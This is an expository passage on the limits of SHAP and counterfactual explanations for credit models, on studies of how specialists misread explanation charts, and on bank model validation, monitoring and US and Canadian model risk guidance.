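To choose between the debt and history counterfactuals, the analyst must decide how to measure distance. Each changes one of three features, but paying off €4,000 and waiting two years are hard to compare on one scale. The analyst also decides which features may change. If the search covers only features the applicant could change within six months, it will return only the debt counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues do not settle on a measure of distance, and suggest that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful than the single closest one.

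Günther and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that practical programs usually search until they find a nearby case with a different result, without proving that it is the nearest. The applicant may therefore be told that she needs to repay €4,000 when €2,500 would have been enough.

A valid counterfactual can also stop being valid. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old whose bank tells her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. Saving the money takes her two years, and the model may treat a 34-year-old differently. If the model is complicated, even saving more than the suggested amount could lead to another refusal. In another example from the paper, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice was to open a savings account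 with 100 Deutschmarks, but this worked only if the applicant did not also open a checking account.

### Correct answers to different questions

| Question about the applicant | Debt | Short history | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would the factor add to a clean record? | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| What is its share of the gap to a clean record? | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| What is its share of the gap to someone with a short history? | 13 | 0 | 6 |
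| How far would her score fall without it? | 13 | 11 | 6 |
| Would removing it reverse the refusal? | Yes (13%) | Yes (15%) | No (20%) |

There are no mistakes in this table. The missed payment is either the most important factor or the least, and the short history is either irrelevant or enough to decide the case, depending on the question. In a model with three factors anyone can check this by hand. In one with sixty, the analyst sees a single bar chart from a software package, and the package's default settings have already selected a question. Choosing the right question requires someone who knows what the settings do and who will use the answer. (Which of these factors belongs in a refusal notice is partly a legal matter.)

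### Where the outputs go wrong

The calculations so far have been exact and have used a model simple enough to write out in full. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the problems that appear with real models, including explanations that misrepresent the model, change drastically after small changes in the data, or are plausible but misleading.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested how faithful explanations are by trying to rebuild a model's predictions from them. They read each feature's effect off the explanation, added the effects up and compared the total with the model's output on new data. Across 13 real and 9 artificial data sets and four kinds of model, the ranking of the methods depended on whether the features were related. When the features were independent, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, which show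 how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. On real data with related features, SHAP did best. However, only explanations that work by addition can do well on this test. Selbæk and Hammer also left out data sets made up mostly of yes-or-no columns, including a well-known German credit set, so the results may not apply to lenders with similar data.

Instability is easy to produce even in the small example. Suppose a second applicant has the same debt and the same missed payment but a long credit history. Measured against a clean record, the Shapley value of her debt is 4, compared with 8.5 for the first applicant. The difference is correct because the model does treat debt differently when the history is short, but one applicant's values can't be assumed to apply to similar people. In their 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues plotted the SHAP value of age for a heart patient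 and the 50 most similar patients. In one plot, people of almost the same age had both positive and negative values.

Different methods tend to give widely different results for the same case, according to research that Günther and colleagues reviewed in 2025. Some of the variation arises because the methods are designed to answer different questions, and some comes from settings and sampling. These causes are hard to separate because there is no independently known correct explanation (ground truth) to compare the results with.

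Researchers therefore score explanations with indirect metrics, and these have problems of their own. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations on purpose to see which metrics would notice. One established metric could not cope with an explanation whose effects they had shuffled, and the metrics that reward short, concentrated explanations preferred the damaged version to the intact one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that good scores on standard metrics did not go with explanations that fraud analysts found clearer. None of the eight Shapley versions made the analysts more accurate, though several made them more confident. (How specialists misread these outputs is a subject in itself.)

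The lack of a ground truth also allows manipulation. Interventional SHAP runs the model on impossible applicants, so a firm can change how the model treats those applicants and get different SHAP values without changing any real decision. Günther and colleagues proved this for a simple case in which two features are always equal. They also cite work showing that malicious providers can fool many explanation methods and that auditing explanations afterwards is hard. A bank may not need to change the model at all. If it doesn't want to mention an applicant's short credit history, it can choose a reference group in which everyone has a short credit history, and the SHAP value for credit history length drops to zero.

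### What the proofs rule out

Better software will not remove all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its values add up to the gap between the score and the average reference score. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature gets the value it would have if it were considered alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method common for neural networks.

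They consider a user who sees only these values and must decide which of two ways the model responds to one feature near the applicant, for example whether more income would raise or lower her score. They prove that for moderately rich classes of models, including ordinary neural networks, no rule based on the values can guarantee a better result than random guessing. For any set of values, infinitely many pairs of models share those values but behave in opposite ways near the applicant, because the values also depend on how the model treats the reference cases, which may be nothing like her.

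So a positive value does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a value of zero does not mean that the feature makes no difference. In the loan example, the history's value was 0 against the reference applicant with a short history, but removing the history would cut the score from 26% to 15% and reverse the refusal. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, a study of clinical trials inferred from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect.

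The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in the average case, both in theory for simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard data sets.

Günther and colleagues asked in 2025 whether an explanation gives its recipient any information about the model beyond the score. The bank could be using any of many models that give this applicant 26%, and an explanation rules some of them out. They call it informative only if the remaining models are, as a group, less able to fit random data than the original set, a standard measure of complexity. SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. The applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on its output for cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can match all of these and still give almost any output for other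 cases. Counterfactuals also fail if the recipient knows only that the model is a smooth function.

According to the same paper, however, SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows that the tree's depth is limited, and counterfactuals become informative if the recipient knows that the score cannot change too abruptly. The provider can also supply the missing knowledge by stating how much the applicant's data could change while the explanation stays roughly the same.

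Both sets of proofs concern someone who has the explanation but not the model, such as the applicant and often an outside auditor or a bank that bought its model from a vendor. A validator who can run the model is in a much better position. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. To find out whether less debt would help an applicant, the validator can lower the debt in the input and see how the score changes. This requires no attribution method, but it only shows the effect of the change tested.

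### Checking whether SHAP can be trusted

SHAP values come closest to what people expect in an additive model, where a feature's SHAP value depends on that feature alone and shows exactly how the prediction moves when the feature changes. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) proves that SHAP can answer every question about the models in a class only if none of them contains interactions. When there are interactions, SHAP divides each one equally among the features involved, as it did with the 9 points, and the reader cannot recover the interaction from the SHAP values.

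They turn this into a practical check. The analyst trains an additive model on the same data, and if it matches the complex model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, SHAP is generally trustworthy there. If it falls clearly short, the analyst should be wary. Additive models, sometimes with a few pairwise interactions, often do match the best results on data in tables, which is the form that credit data take. (A bank that finds such a match might also wonder why it needs the complex model.)

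A match in this check does not prove that a model has no interactions, because when features are correlated, an additive model can represent some functions that contain interactions in the sense of the theorem. A close overall fit can also hide errors in the cases that matter. If the eight combinations in the loan example were equally common, the best additive model would capture 88% of the variation in the scores, but it would wrongly predict a refusal for both of the changes that would get the applicant the loan. It would put her at 15.25% after she paid off her debt, where the real model gives 13%, and at 17.25% with the short history removed, where the real model gives 15%.

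It therefore makes sense to check near the particular case as well. Günther and colleagues (2026) take the 50 people most similar to the person, vary one feature for each of them while holding the rest fixed, and plot the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the band between these is narrow, the SHAP values describe the model's behaviour in that neighbourhood reasonably well. In one of their examples, the band was very wide. The SHAP values for age rose with age among similar patients, but raising only this patient's age lowered the predicted risk.

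How to read SHAP values also depends on the type of model. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) concludes that no universal procedure exists. The analyst has to pick a reference group, decide how to treat correlated features, and test for interactions, even though running the software takes only a few lines of code. The analyst should record these choices next to the chart, since a reader cannot work them out from the bars.

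## How specialists make sense of a model, and misread it

An analyst can pick a sensible reference group, test for interactions, record both choices next to the chart and still misread it. Producing an explanation takes software and some statistics, but understanding the model also requires noticing when the chart shows something that should not be there, which people trained in machine learning often fail to do.

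### Six problems in a data set

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this on data scientists at a large technology company. They interviewed six data scientists about problems in their daily work, then built those problems into an exercise with 1994 US census data and models that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven participants each received the data, a trained model, a set of charts and a printed tutorial, and could explore them freely before answering questions. Five had SHAP charts, and the other six had charts taken directly from an additive model.

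| Problem | What the researchers asked about | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Age set to the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | Age and income | 4 of 11 |
| One employer under three names, such as "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker" | Type of employer and income | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice, as a label and as a number | Each version and income | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly hours grouped into arbitrary bands | Hours and income | 3 of 11 |
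| Data from 1994 | Whether the model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to learn from | How to improve the model from 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

Most participants noticed a problem only where the question practically contained the answer. The other questions still directed them to the right feature, which is help a validator at work doesn't get. The marking was also generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem. Yet participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

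The age problem produced a spike in the charts at 38. One participant observed that 38 had the strongest positive influence on income, could not say why, and decided that it "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test on age, saw that the result matched SHAP, and concluded "All's good!" But the test used the same corrupted data, so its result would have matched the chart anyway.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model than the others, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated it just as ready for use. About two thirds of all respondents considered the model ready. Only 5.6% could accurately explain the score axis in the chart of a single prediction, and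 more than half did not understand it at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

People with the additive model's charts read them more accurately than people with SHAP charts, which is an argument for simpler models. But a chart that matches the model exactly can still mislead its reader. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), 18 of 43 researchers and practitioners surveyed said they used inherently interpretable models, and none of the 18 reported a quantitative check that their explanations were correct. They did not need to check that the explanations matched the models, but they would still need to check whether their colleagues understood the explanations.

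### Settling for a plausible story

Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, explain such mistakes with sensemaking theory, which the organisational theorist Karl Weick developed to describe how people deal with surprising events. Sensemaking is the process by which people build a plausible account of something they do not yet understand. According to Weick, they stop once the account is good enough to let them get on with their work. Kaur's group turned his seven properties of sensemaking into claims about people who read explanations of models. For someone reading a SHAP chart of the loan model, these claims imply roughly the following:

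| Property | What it predicts about the reader |
|---|---|
| Identity | A modeller who is proud of the model prefers the reading in which it works well |
| Social setting | The same chart convinces one team and not another, depending on their norms and on who will hear the conclusion |
| Looking back | A reader who sees the bars before thinking about how the model should behave understands it less well |
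| Enactment (people's own actions shape the situation they interpret) | Starting with the overall chart leads to a different understanding from starting with one applicant |
| Ongoing activity | An interruption that annoys or pleases the reader changes what the reader takes from the chart |
| Extracted cues | The longest bar or brightest colour stands in for the whole model |
| Plausibility over accuracy | A reader who has found one sensible story does not look for the correct one |

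In one of their examples, a radiologist uses software to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The software highlights the parts of the image that influenced its result, including the lungs but also the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Those markers happened to predict the diagnosis in the training data, but a model that relies on them is unsound. A radiologist who sees the highlights right away can easily focus on the lungs and agree with the software, while one who first considered which areas should matter would have more reason to question the markers.

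The radiologist and the people in the paper's other examples are hypothetical, and the researchers do not claim that these properties caused the failures they describe. Some of the claims are also too vague to test. It would be hard to find a result that contradicted the claim that social context affects how well explanations work. The claims about plausibility and about looking back are more specific, and they fit what the data scientist said about the spike at 38. They may also account for two findings about SHAP that *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (Hancox-Li and Kumar, 2021) presents together: it gave data scientists little help in spotting problems with the data, but it was good at producing explanations that fit human intuition. Readers have little reason to keep looking for problems when a chart fits their intuition.

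### Working with and without charts

Everyone in the 2020 study had charts, so it could not show whether the charts helped. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a comparison group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They randomly divided 119 machine learning practitioners into five groups and gave them census data similar to the earlier study's, with two of the same faults. Four groups had ready-made charts or interactive dashboards. The fifth had an ordinary model and some hints, and had to write code for any charts they wanted. Everyone answered the same five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

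The group without ready-made tools answered 59% of the questions correctly and took about 20 minutes. The other groups answered 41% to 44% correctly and took three to five minutes. People found the dashboards harder work than the static charts, but the dashboards did not improve accuracy. The researchers conclude that the tools encouraged people to settle for a good-enough answer.

Another explanation is that many in the SHAP group may have been guessing. Each question had five options and two counted as correct, so random picks would score 40% on average. The SHAP group scored 42%. Of its 125 answers, 32 were classed as "accurate", 69 as "plausible" and 24 as "inaccurate", while random picks would give about 25, 75 and 25. Participants received a $25 gift card whatever their score, and some may have clicked through without trying. The experiment shows that people can look at a professional-looking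 chart and learn almost nothing from it. It is weaker evidence that a validator who has a week for the work and must sign a report would do worse with charts than without them.

Experience gave specialists limited protection against misreading a model. In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. In the 2024 experiment, experienced people still settled for plausible answers, though those who had spent more hours with such tools were slightly less likely to pick the answer that merely looked right on the chart.

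Confidence is an even less reliable guide, and a manager cannot use it to tell whether an analyst has understood the model. It rose with accuracy in the 2020 survey but fell as accuracy rose in 2024. The 2024 result may partly reflect differences between the groups, since the people without ready-made tools were both more accurate and less confident.

### Training and faith in numbers

Technical training can also create misplaced trust. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots making identical movements across a field of boulders to fetch supplies. One robot gave reasons in plain English, and another only announced each move. The third displayed the numbers the software used to choose its moves, but they were unlabelled, so nobody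 could tell which number belonged to which move.

The students rated the robot with unlabelled numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, although their training should have helped them see that such numbers explain nothing. Their odds of ranking it higher were about twice those of the untrained group, who also trusted the numbers, but less. Ehsan and colleagues found that some of the untrained group thought the robot must be intelligent because they could not understand it, while some students felt they could work with numbers.

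Overall, participants ranked the robot that gave reasons highest. Its reasons came from a separate language system trained to produce reasons a person might give for the same moves, so the most popular explanation was a plausible story in Weick's sense. The trained group were students judging cartoon robots, and experienced model validators might be more sceptical, but the students had already taken exams on the method that produced the numbers.

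### Charts put into words

An obvious remedy for misread charts is to describe them in words. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under EU data protection law, some participants found SHAP charts confusing and one asked for more written text. Language models can now write this text in seconds.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) recruited 128 people online and showed them seven charts, including SHAP and LIME charts, with and without a description by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the description, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains were largest among people with the least experience of such charts.

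Nobody tested whether the participants actually understood the models. The data scientists in the 2020 study also felt that they understood their charts, so a higher rating on this scale is weak evidence of how many faults a reader would catch. The descriptions also went beyond interpreting the chart. Truss and colleagues had instructed the language model to include accuracy gains from published studies where available, and the text about a circuit-board inspector included a reported rise in defect detection from 82% to 93% with such images. A reader could reasonably trust the system more after learning that, without understanding the chart any better. Truss and colleagues did not ask the language model to look for anything odd.

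Experiments that measure performance are less encouraging. In the fraud-detection study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, SHAP raised confidence but not accuracy. The study covered 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional analysts. Their screens showed reasons in plain language next to the SHAP bars, and the comparison included cases with no explanation. The wording probably came from simple templates, and a good language model might do better. A bank that wants to use one could test whether it flags the spike at 38 in the chart as a likely data error or attributes it to earnings peaking at that age.

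### Testing the reader

Analysts can protect themselves by writing down how they expect the model to behave before they open a chart. For the loan model, an analyst might write that risk should rise with every missed payment, that it should fall as income grows and then level off, and that no single age should stand out. If the chart then shows a spike at age 38, the spike contradicts a written prediction, and the analyst has to investigate it or justify ignoring it. Sensemaking theory supports this practice, and a participant in the 2020 study said it was hard to judge the tool's output without a hypothesis. The 2024 group that wrote its own code got better results, which also suggests the practice helps, but that group differed from the others in several respects, and none of these studies tested written predictions directly.

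The prediction should cover the shape of each effect as well as its direction. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people to rate how much mental effort different curves required, and the number of peaks and dips explained 86% of the variation in the average ratings. A team might therefore smooth its charts to make them easier to read, but in the census data that could have removed the one peak that revealed the error.

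An organisation can test whether analysts would notice a fault by planting one. A colleague adds a realistic error to a copy of the training data and retrains the model on it. For the loan model, the colleague might take a tenth of the borrowers who repaid and replace their incomes with the average income. The colleague checks that the error visibly changes the charts, because otherwise a miss would be the tool's failure rather than the analyst's. The analyst then gets the usual charts and amount of time, with no hint about which feature to examine, and records any concerns and a level of confidence before learning the answer.

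Some of the copies should contain no planted error, since an analyst who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. All participants in the 2020 study had faulty data, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. The exercise also needs more than one or two faults, because anyone can miss one. The faulty models must be kept separate from the live system.

Of these practices, the planted-fault test has the most direct evidence behind it, because it measures what the organisation wants to know. In a 2020 study, it revealed a weakness that participants' confidence ratings had hidden. But the researchers used planted faults to test people, not to train them, so a bank should not assume that the exercise makes its analysts better. A good score also doesn't show whether analysts would catch kinds of error that the test left out.

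A second analyst makes it more likely that an error is noticed, provided that the two work separately. If each has a 4 in 11 chance of noticing the age error, as in the 2020 study, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (7/11)², or about 60%. For the duplicated employer, which one person in eleven noticed, it is only 17%. Both figures assume that the analysts' mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic if they took the same course and look at the same chart. Having the second analyst query the model directly instead of reading the chart would help. Kaur and colleagues suggested in 2022 that members of a medical team should each review a diagnosis alone before discussing it, but did not test the idea. The 2020 study gives some reason to keep people apart, since several participants trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used.

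Spotting some faults takes knowledge of the business more than of statistics. Someone who had worked in federal personnel would probably recognise immediately that three names referred to one employer. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies, who described interpretability as something that people in different roles work out together. The researchers call these roles builders, breakers and consumers, and found that people in them compare their ideas of how the model works. The interviews show that companies work this way, but not that doing so catches more errors.

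Knowledge of the subject can also make it easier to explain an error away. One respondent in the 2020 survey approved of the model's higher income predictions for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit assets. In the 2024 experiment, some participants justified wrong answers by appealing to common sense about who earns more. It is therefore safer to ask the loan officer or collections manager what the model should do before showing them what it does.

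## Validating the model before and during use

The first part of validation is writing down what loan officers and collections managers expect of a model, and the rest is testing the model. Banks have the longest experience with this, partly because a bad credit model loses them money. They normally validate a model before using it. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may force a bank to use a model before validating it, provided the bank tells users about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use.

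### Tests before the first decision

The validator usually begins with conceptual soundness, which is whether the design could do the job if the developers implemented it perfectly. Suppose the bank's model predicts whether a borrower will fall three payments behind within a year, but the roof loan runs for five years. Borrowers who get into trouble in the fourth year may differ from those who get into trouble in the first. If they do, the score is a poor basis for pricing the whole loan. Spotting this problem requires knowledge of both statistics and lending.

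US guidance calls for a critical review of the modelling choices, assumptions, data selection and developers' own tests. For some models, the agencies accept that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than examining the theory. This is reasonable for a model made of several hundred decision trees, which has little theory to examine, but a chart of what a model does cannot show whether it should do it. Poor reviews of conceptual soundness tend to paraphrase the developers' document, listing their assumptions without identifying the one that would do the most damage if it were wrong.

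Data checks come next. *Guideline E-23* from OSFI, Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, calls for regular checks for outliers, missing values and inconsistencies, and for data that represent the model's target population. Software can count outliers and missing values, but it takes longer to trace a sample of records back to their sources and find out when each field was filled in. Suppose "days since the bank last phoned the customer" predicts default remarkably well. If the collections department phones people who have stopped paying, the field reflects defaults that have already happened, and it will be blank for every new applicant. This problem, which statisticians call leakage, makes a model look excellent in every test that uses the same data.

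Finding leakage takes database skills and persistence with colleagues in other departments. A validator who tests only the developers' cleaned file has not properly checked the data, because the cleaning may have introduced errors. For example, the false spike at age 38 in the census exercise came from filling in an average.

The validator then builds a simpler model from the same data, usually a logistic regression, to see how much the complex model improves predictions. The validator should test both on loans made after those used to train them, because the bank will use data on past customers to predict how new ones will repay. Suppose each model picks the best 8,000 of 10,000 past loans whose outcomes are known, and they agree on 7,700. Suppose also that 30 of the 300 loans picked only by the complex model defaulted, compared with 45 of the 300 picked only by the simple one. The complex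 model avoided 15 defaults, but the standard error, a measure of how much such a figure typically varies by chance, is about 9, so the advantage could easily be luck. Even if it is real, the bank might prefer to accept 15 more defaults in 8,000 loans and have a model its staff can read.

The comparison is only fair if the validator can build a good simple model. Teams often spend months tuning the complex model and only an afternoon on the simple one, so a reviewer should ask how many versions of each the team tried. A bank can also reverse the roles and use the complex model to challenge the simple one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggested insurers could restrict complex AI to challenging and fine-tuning their traditional models.

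Sensitivity tests show how the output responds when the inputs or assumptions change. For instance, the validator can add one missed payment to each of 100,000 old applications and count how many scores improve, which should be none. The validator can also retrain the model on a different random sample of loans and count the applicants whose decision changes. This shows how much individual decisions depend on which loans happened to be in the training data.

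A validator needs programming skills to run these tests and judgement to choose them. In the three-factor model from the discussion of Shapley values, a validator who tested high debt and a short credit history separately would expect a risk of 11% for an applicant with both, but the model gives 20%. If a report describes only tests that changed one input at a time by a small amount, the validator has probably missed effects like this.

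### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Once borrowers have had time to default, the validator can compare the predicted defaults with the actual ones. Suppose the bank made 1,000 loans to applicants who scored about 144, while its cut-off was still 140. On the bank's scale, that score means an 8% chance of default, so the model predicts 80 defaults, but 110 borrowers default.

If the borrowers default independently of one another, the standard error of the number of defaults is

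√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 8.6

The 30 extra defaults are therefore 3.5 standard errors above the expected number. If the true default rate were 8%, fewer than one in a thousand such groups would have 110 or more defaults by chance.

Fifty of these borrowers are self-employed. Their predicted default rate is also 8%, or 4 defaults, and 6 of them default. Their actual rate of 12% is further from the prediction than the 11% for the whole group, but the standard error for 50 people is √(50 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 1.9 defaults, so the excess of 2 is only about one standard error. If the model were accurate, a group of this size would have six or more defaults about one time in five.

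The validator may conclude from the full group that 8% was too low for these borrowers over this period. The true rate was probably between 9% and 13%. The difference between 8% and 11% is about 10 points on the bank's scale. If the error is similar at other scores, the bank could correct for it by deducting 10 points from every score or by raising the cut-off by 10. The validator has to check the other scores separately, because overestimates for some borrowers can cancel out underestimates for others and leave the total looking right.

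The result does not show why the model was wrong. The bank may have attracted a different sort of customer, or a recession may have hit everyone. A recession also undermines the calculation, because borrowers who lose their jobs together do not default independently. With a correlation of only 0.01 between two borrowers' defaults, the standard error rises from 8.6 to about 28, and the 30 extra defaults are no longer unusual. Before blaming the model, the validator should find out whether defaults also rose at other lenders.

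The 50 self-employed borrowers support much weaker conclusions. Their true default rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%, so it would be wrong to report either that the model underestimates risk for self-employed people or that it is accurate for them. Six defaults is also about what we would expect at the 11% rate of everybody else. The validator would need about 400 self-employed borrowers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 12%, and getting that many might mean combining several years of loans.

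Testing many subgroups can produce false alarms. If the validator tests twenty separate groups and flags any that are two or more standard errors off, there is about a 60% chance of flagging at least one even when the model is perfect. Deciding beforehand which groups to test helps, as does checking any surprising result on new loans.

All this takes someone who is comfortable with sampling error. The clearest sign of bad work is a table of default rates by subgroup with no group sizes or standard errors, because managers may react to the largest gap even if it is due to chance. A subtler failure is to forget that the bank gets no new outcomes for applicants it refuses. Now that it has raised its cut-off to 160, it can't learn whether it is right to refuse applicants who score 144 unless it lends to a few of them anyway.

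### Monitoring

A model that predicts default within a year takes at least a year to prove wrong, so banks also watch for earlier signs, such as a change in who applies. One common measure, the population stability index, compares the current share of applicants in each score band, *a*, with the share when the bank built the model, *e*:

Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose the bank originally divided its applicants into five score bands of 20% each, and the shares, from the lowest scores to the highest, are now 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The index is about 0.14. As a rule of thumb, analysts investigate values above 0.1 and treat values above 0.25 as a major shift. The index does not measure whether the model still predicts well for the bank's new applicants.

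OSFI expects institutions to define thresholds for such measures and to plan what to do if performance deteriorates. It also lists events that should prompt a new review, including changes to the model, significant changes in the data and breaches of the thresholds. If a model keeps learning from new data after launch, the institution has to set its own criteria for what counts as a material change to the model.

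Monitoring requires data engineers who can keep the figures coming in and a manager with the authority to suspend the model. When monitoring has failed, the records often show that the model crossed a threshold month after month and nobody acted, or that somebody raised the threshold shortly after the model crossed it.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Live use can also reverse a result that looked settled in testing, as it did in Amsterdam. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on Smart Check, a model the city built to select welfare applications for investigation. The developers chose a type of additive model that people can read directly. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, not including nationality, gender or age.

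The city compared how often the model wrongly flagged applicants from different groups, and found that the rate was higher for non-Dutch applicants. Leaving out nationality had not prevented this, since other features can carry similar information. The team then changed how much weight each past case had in the training data, and the disparity shrank.

In a pilot on real applications, the bias reappeared, but the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at picking out the applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned the project.

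Some of the change could have been chance, because pilots are small. If a pilot wrongly flagged 30 of 200 women and 20 of 200 men (invented figures), the gap would be only 1.5 standard errors. The past investigations were also a doubtful guide to new applicants, because officials had chosen whom to investigate. Reweighting those cases could correct an imbalance among people the city had already investigated without correcting it among first-time applicants.

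Amsterdam had a readable model and had tested it for bias before launch, but still needed the pilot to find these problems. The comparison with caseworkers was especially useful because, if the city had looked only at fairness, it might have kept adjusting the weights of a model that did not improve on its existing procedure.

### Effective challenge

Finding a fault achieves little if nobody has to act on it, so US bank supervisors ask for "effective challenge", which depends on the reviewers' expertise, independence and standing. Suppose the validator finds the 10-point error two weeks before the bank starts advertising home-improvement loans. An expert validator can tell the error from noise. Independence means that the validator's bonus does not depend on the campaign, and standing means that the head of lending cannot set the report aside and go ahead.

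The US agencies once went into more detail about this. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, the 2011 guidance discussed separate reporting lines, validators' pay and their explicit authority to challenge developers. Under the 2026 version, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, "rather than on organizational structure". This change has some merit, since a separate department can approve models without proper scrutiny, and a small bank may not have enough specialists to form one. But an examiner can see from an organisation chart whether the validator reports to the head of lending, whereas judging rigour requires reading and understanding the validation.

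One practical test is to count how many of the bank's last twenty validations led to a change in a model, a limit on its use or a delay. If none did, the validators probably lack one of the three conditions, though the developers may instead be exceptionally good. The reviewer can then ask which findings the validators raised, who rejected them and on what grounds.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2, and Canada's alternative

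In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued their first joint guidance on model risk management, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. In the covering letter to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), they attribute the change to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. Canada's new guideline, E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, adopts the opposite approach on several points.

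| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | E-23 (Canada, 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Mainly those with assets of $1 billion or more | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion | All federally regulated financial institutions |
| Definition of a model | Quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods; no longer mentions mathematical theories | Statistical techniques, including AI, and judgemental assumptions that turn data into results |
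| Generative AI and agents | Not addressed | Excluded | Same principles as for other models |
| Detail on validation | Includes checks of computer code and analysis of overrides | Much shorter, with few specific procedures | Lists review triggers and possible contents of a review |

The narrower US definition leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The bank's rule of refusing scores below 160 would therefore probably not count as a model by itself. A points table that experienced lenders drew up from judgement alone probably would not count either, although Canada's definition appears to cover it. A table derived by logistic regression does apply statistical theory, but a US bank could argue that it is not "complex". Orrick advises banks to review which of their tools still need full treatment. The agencies also withdrew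 older material on lending, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on how to examine credit scoring models, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as rescinded.

SR 26-2 may still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on models. The guidance is not itself enforceable, but the agencies can act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management.

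Orrick reports complaints that supervisors had applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially to community banks. Those banks now have more flexibility. An experienced validation team probably loses little from the change because it knows what to test, but a less experienced team has lost much of its checklist.

The exclusion of generative and agentic AI leaves a larger gap. The agencies called these systems new and fast-changing, and left each bank to decide on suitable controls under its general risk management. They also promised a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI. On 12 June 2026, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats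 grow* describes a different request, which the FDIC has published about examinations of banks' information technology and which does not replace the promised one.

Examiners were already asking banks how they used AI in lending, according to CNA's sources. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which it classes as "Super Intelligence". The framework suggests judging a system more by the possible consequences of failure than by its technical sophistication, so a simple agent that can move money may deserve more attention than an advanced model that drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In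 Banking* (2026), the framework also recognises that a one-time validation may be insufficient for systems whose output varies.

Canadian institutions asked for a narrower definition too, but OSFI replied that it had left the definition "intentionally broad", according to the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23* (2025). Some also asked whether low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, could be exempt from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI left each institution to rate the risk of its own use.

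That discretion makes E-23 less strict than its scope suggests. A model's risk rating determines how often and how thoroughly an institution reviews it, and models with negligible risk don't have to go through the full process. When institutions with hundreds of models asked how often to validate them, OSFI declined to set a frequency. A Canadian bank could therefore comply on paper by rating its models too low, although the reviewers are supposed to check the ratings.

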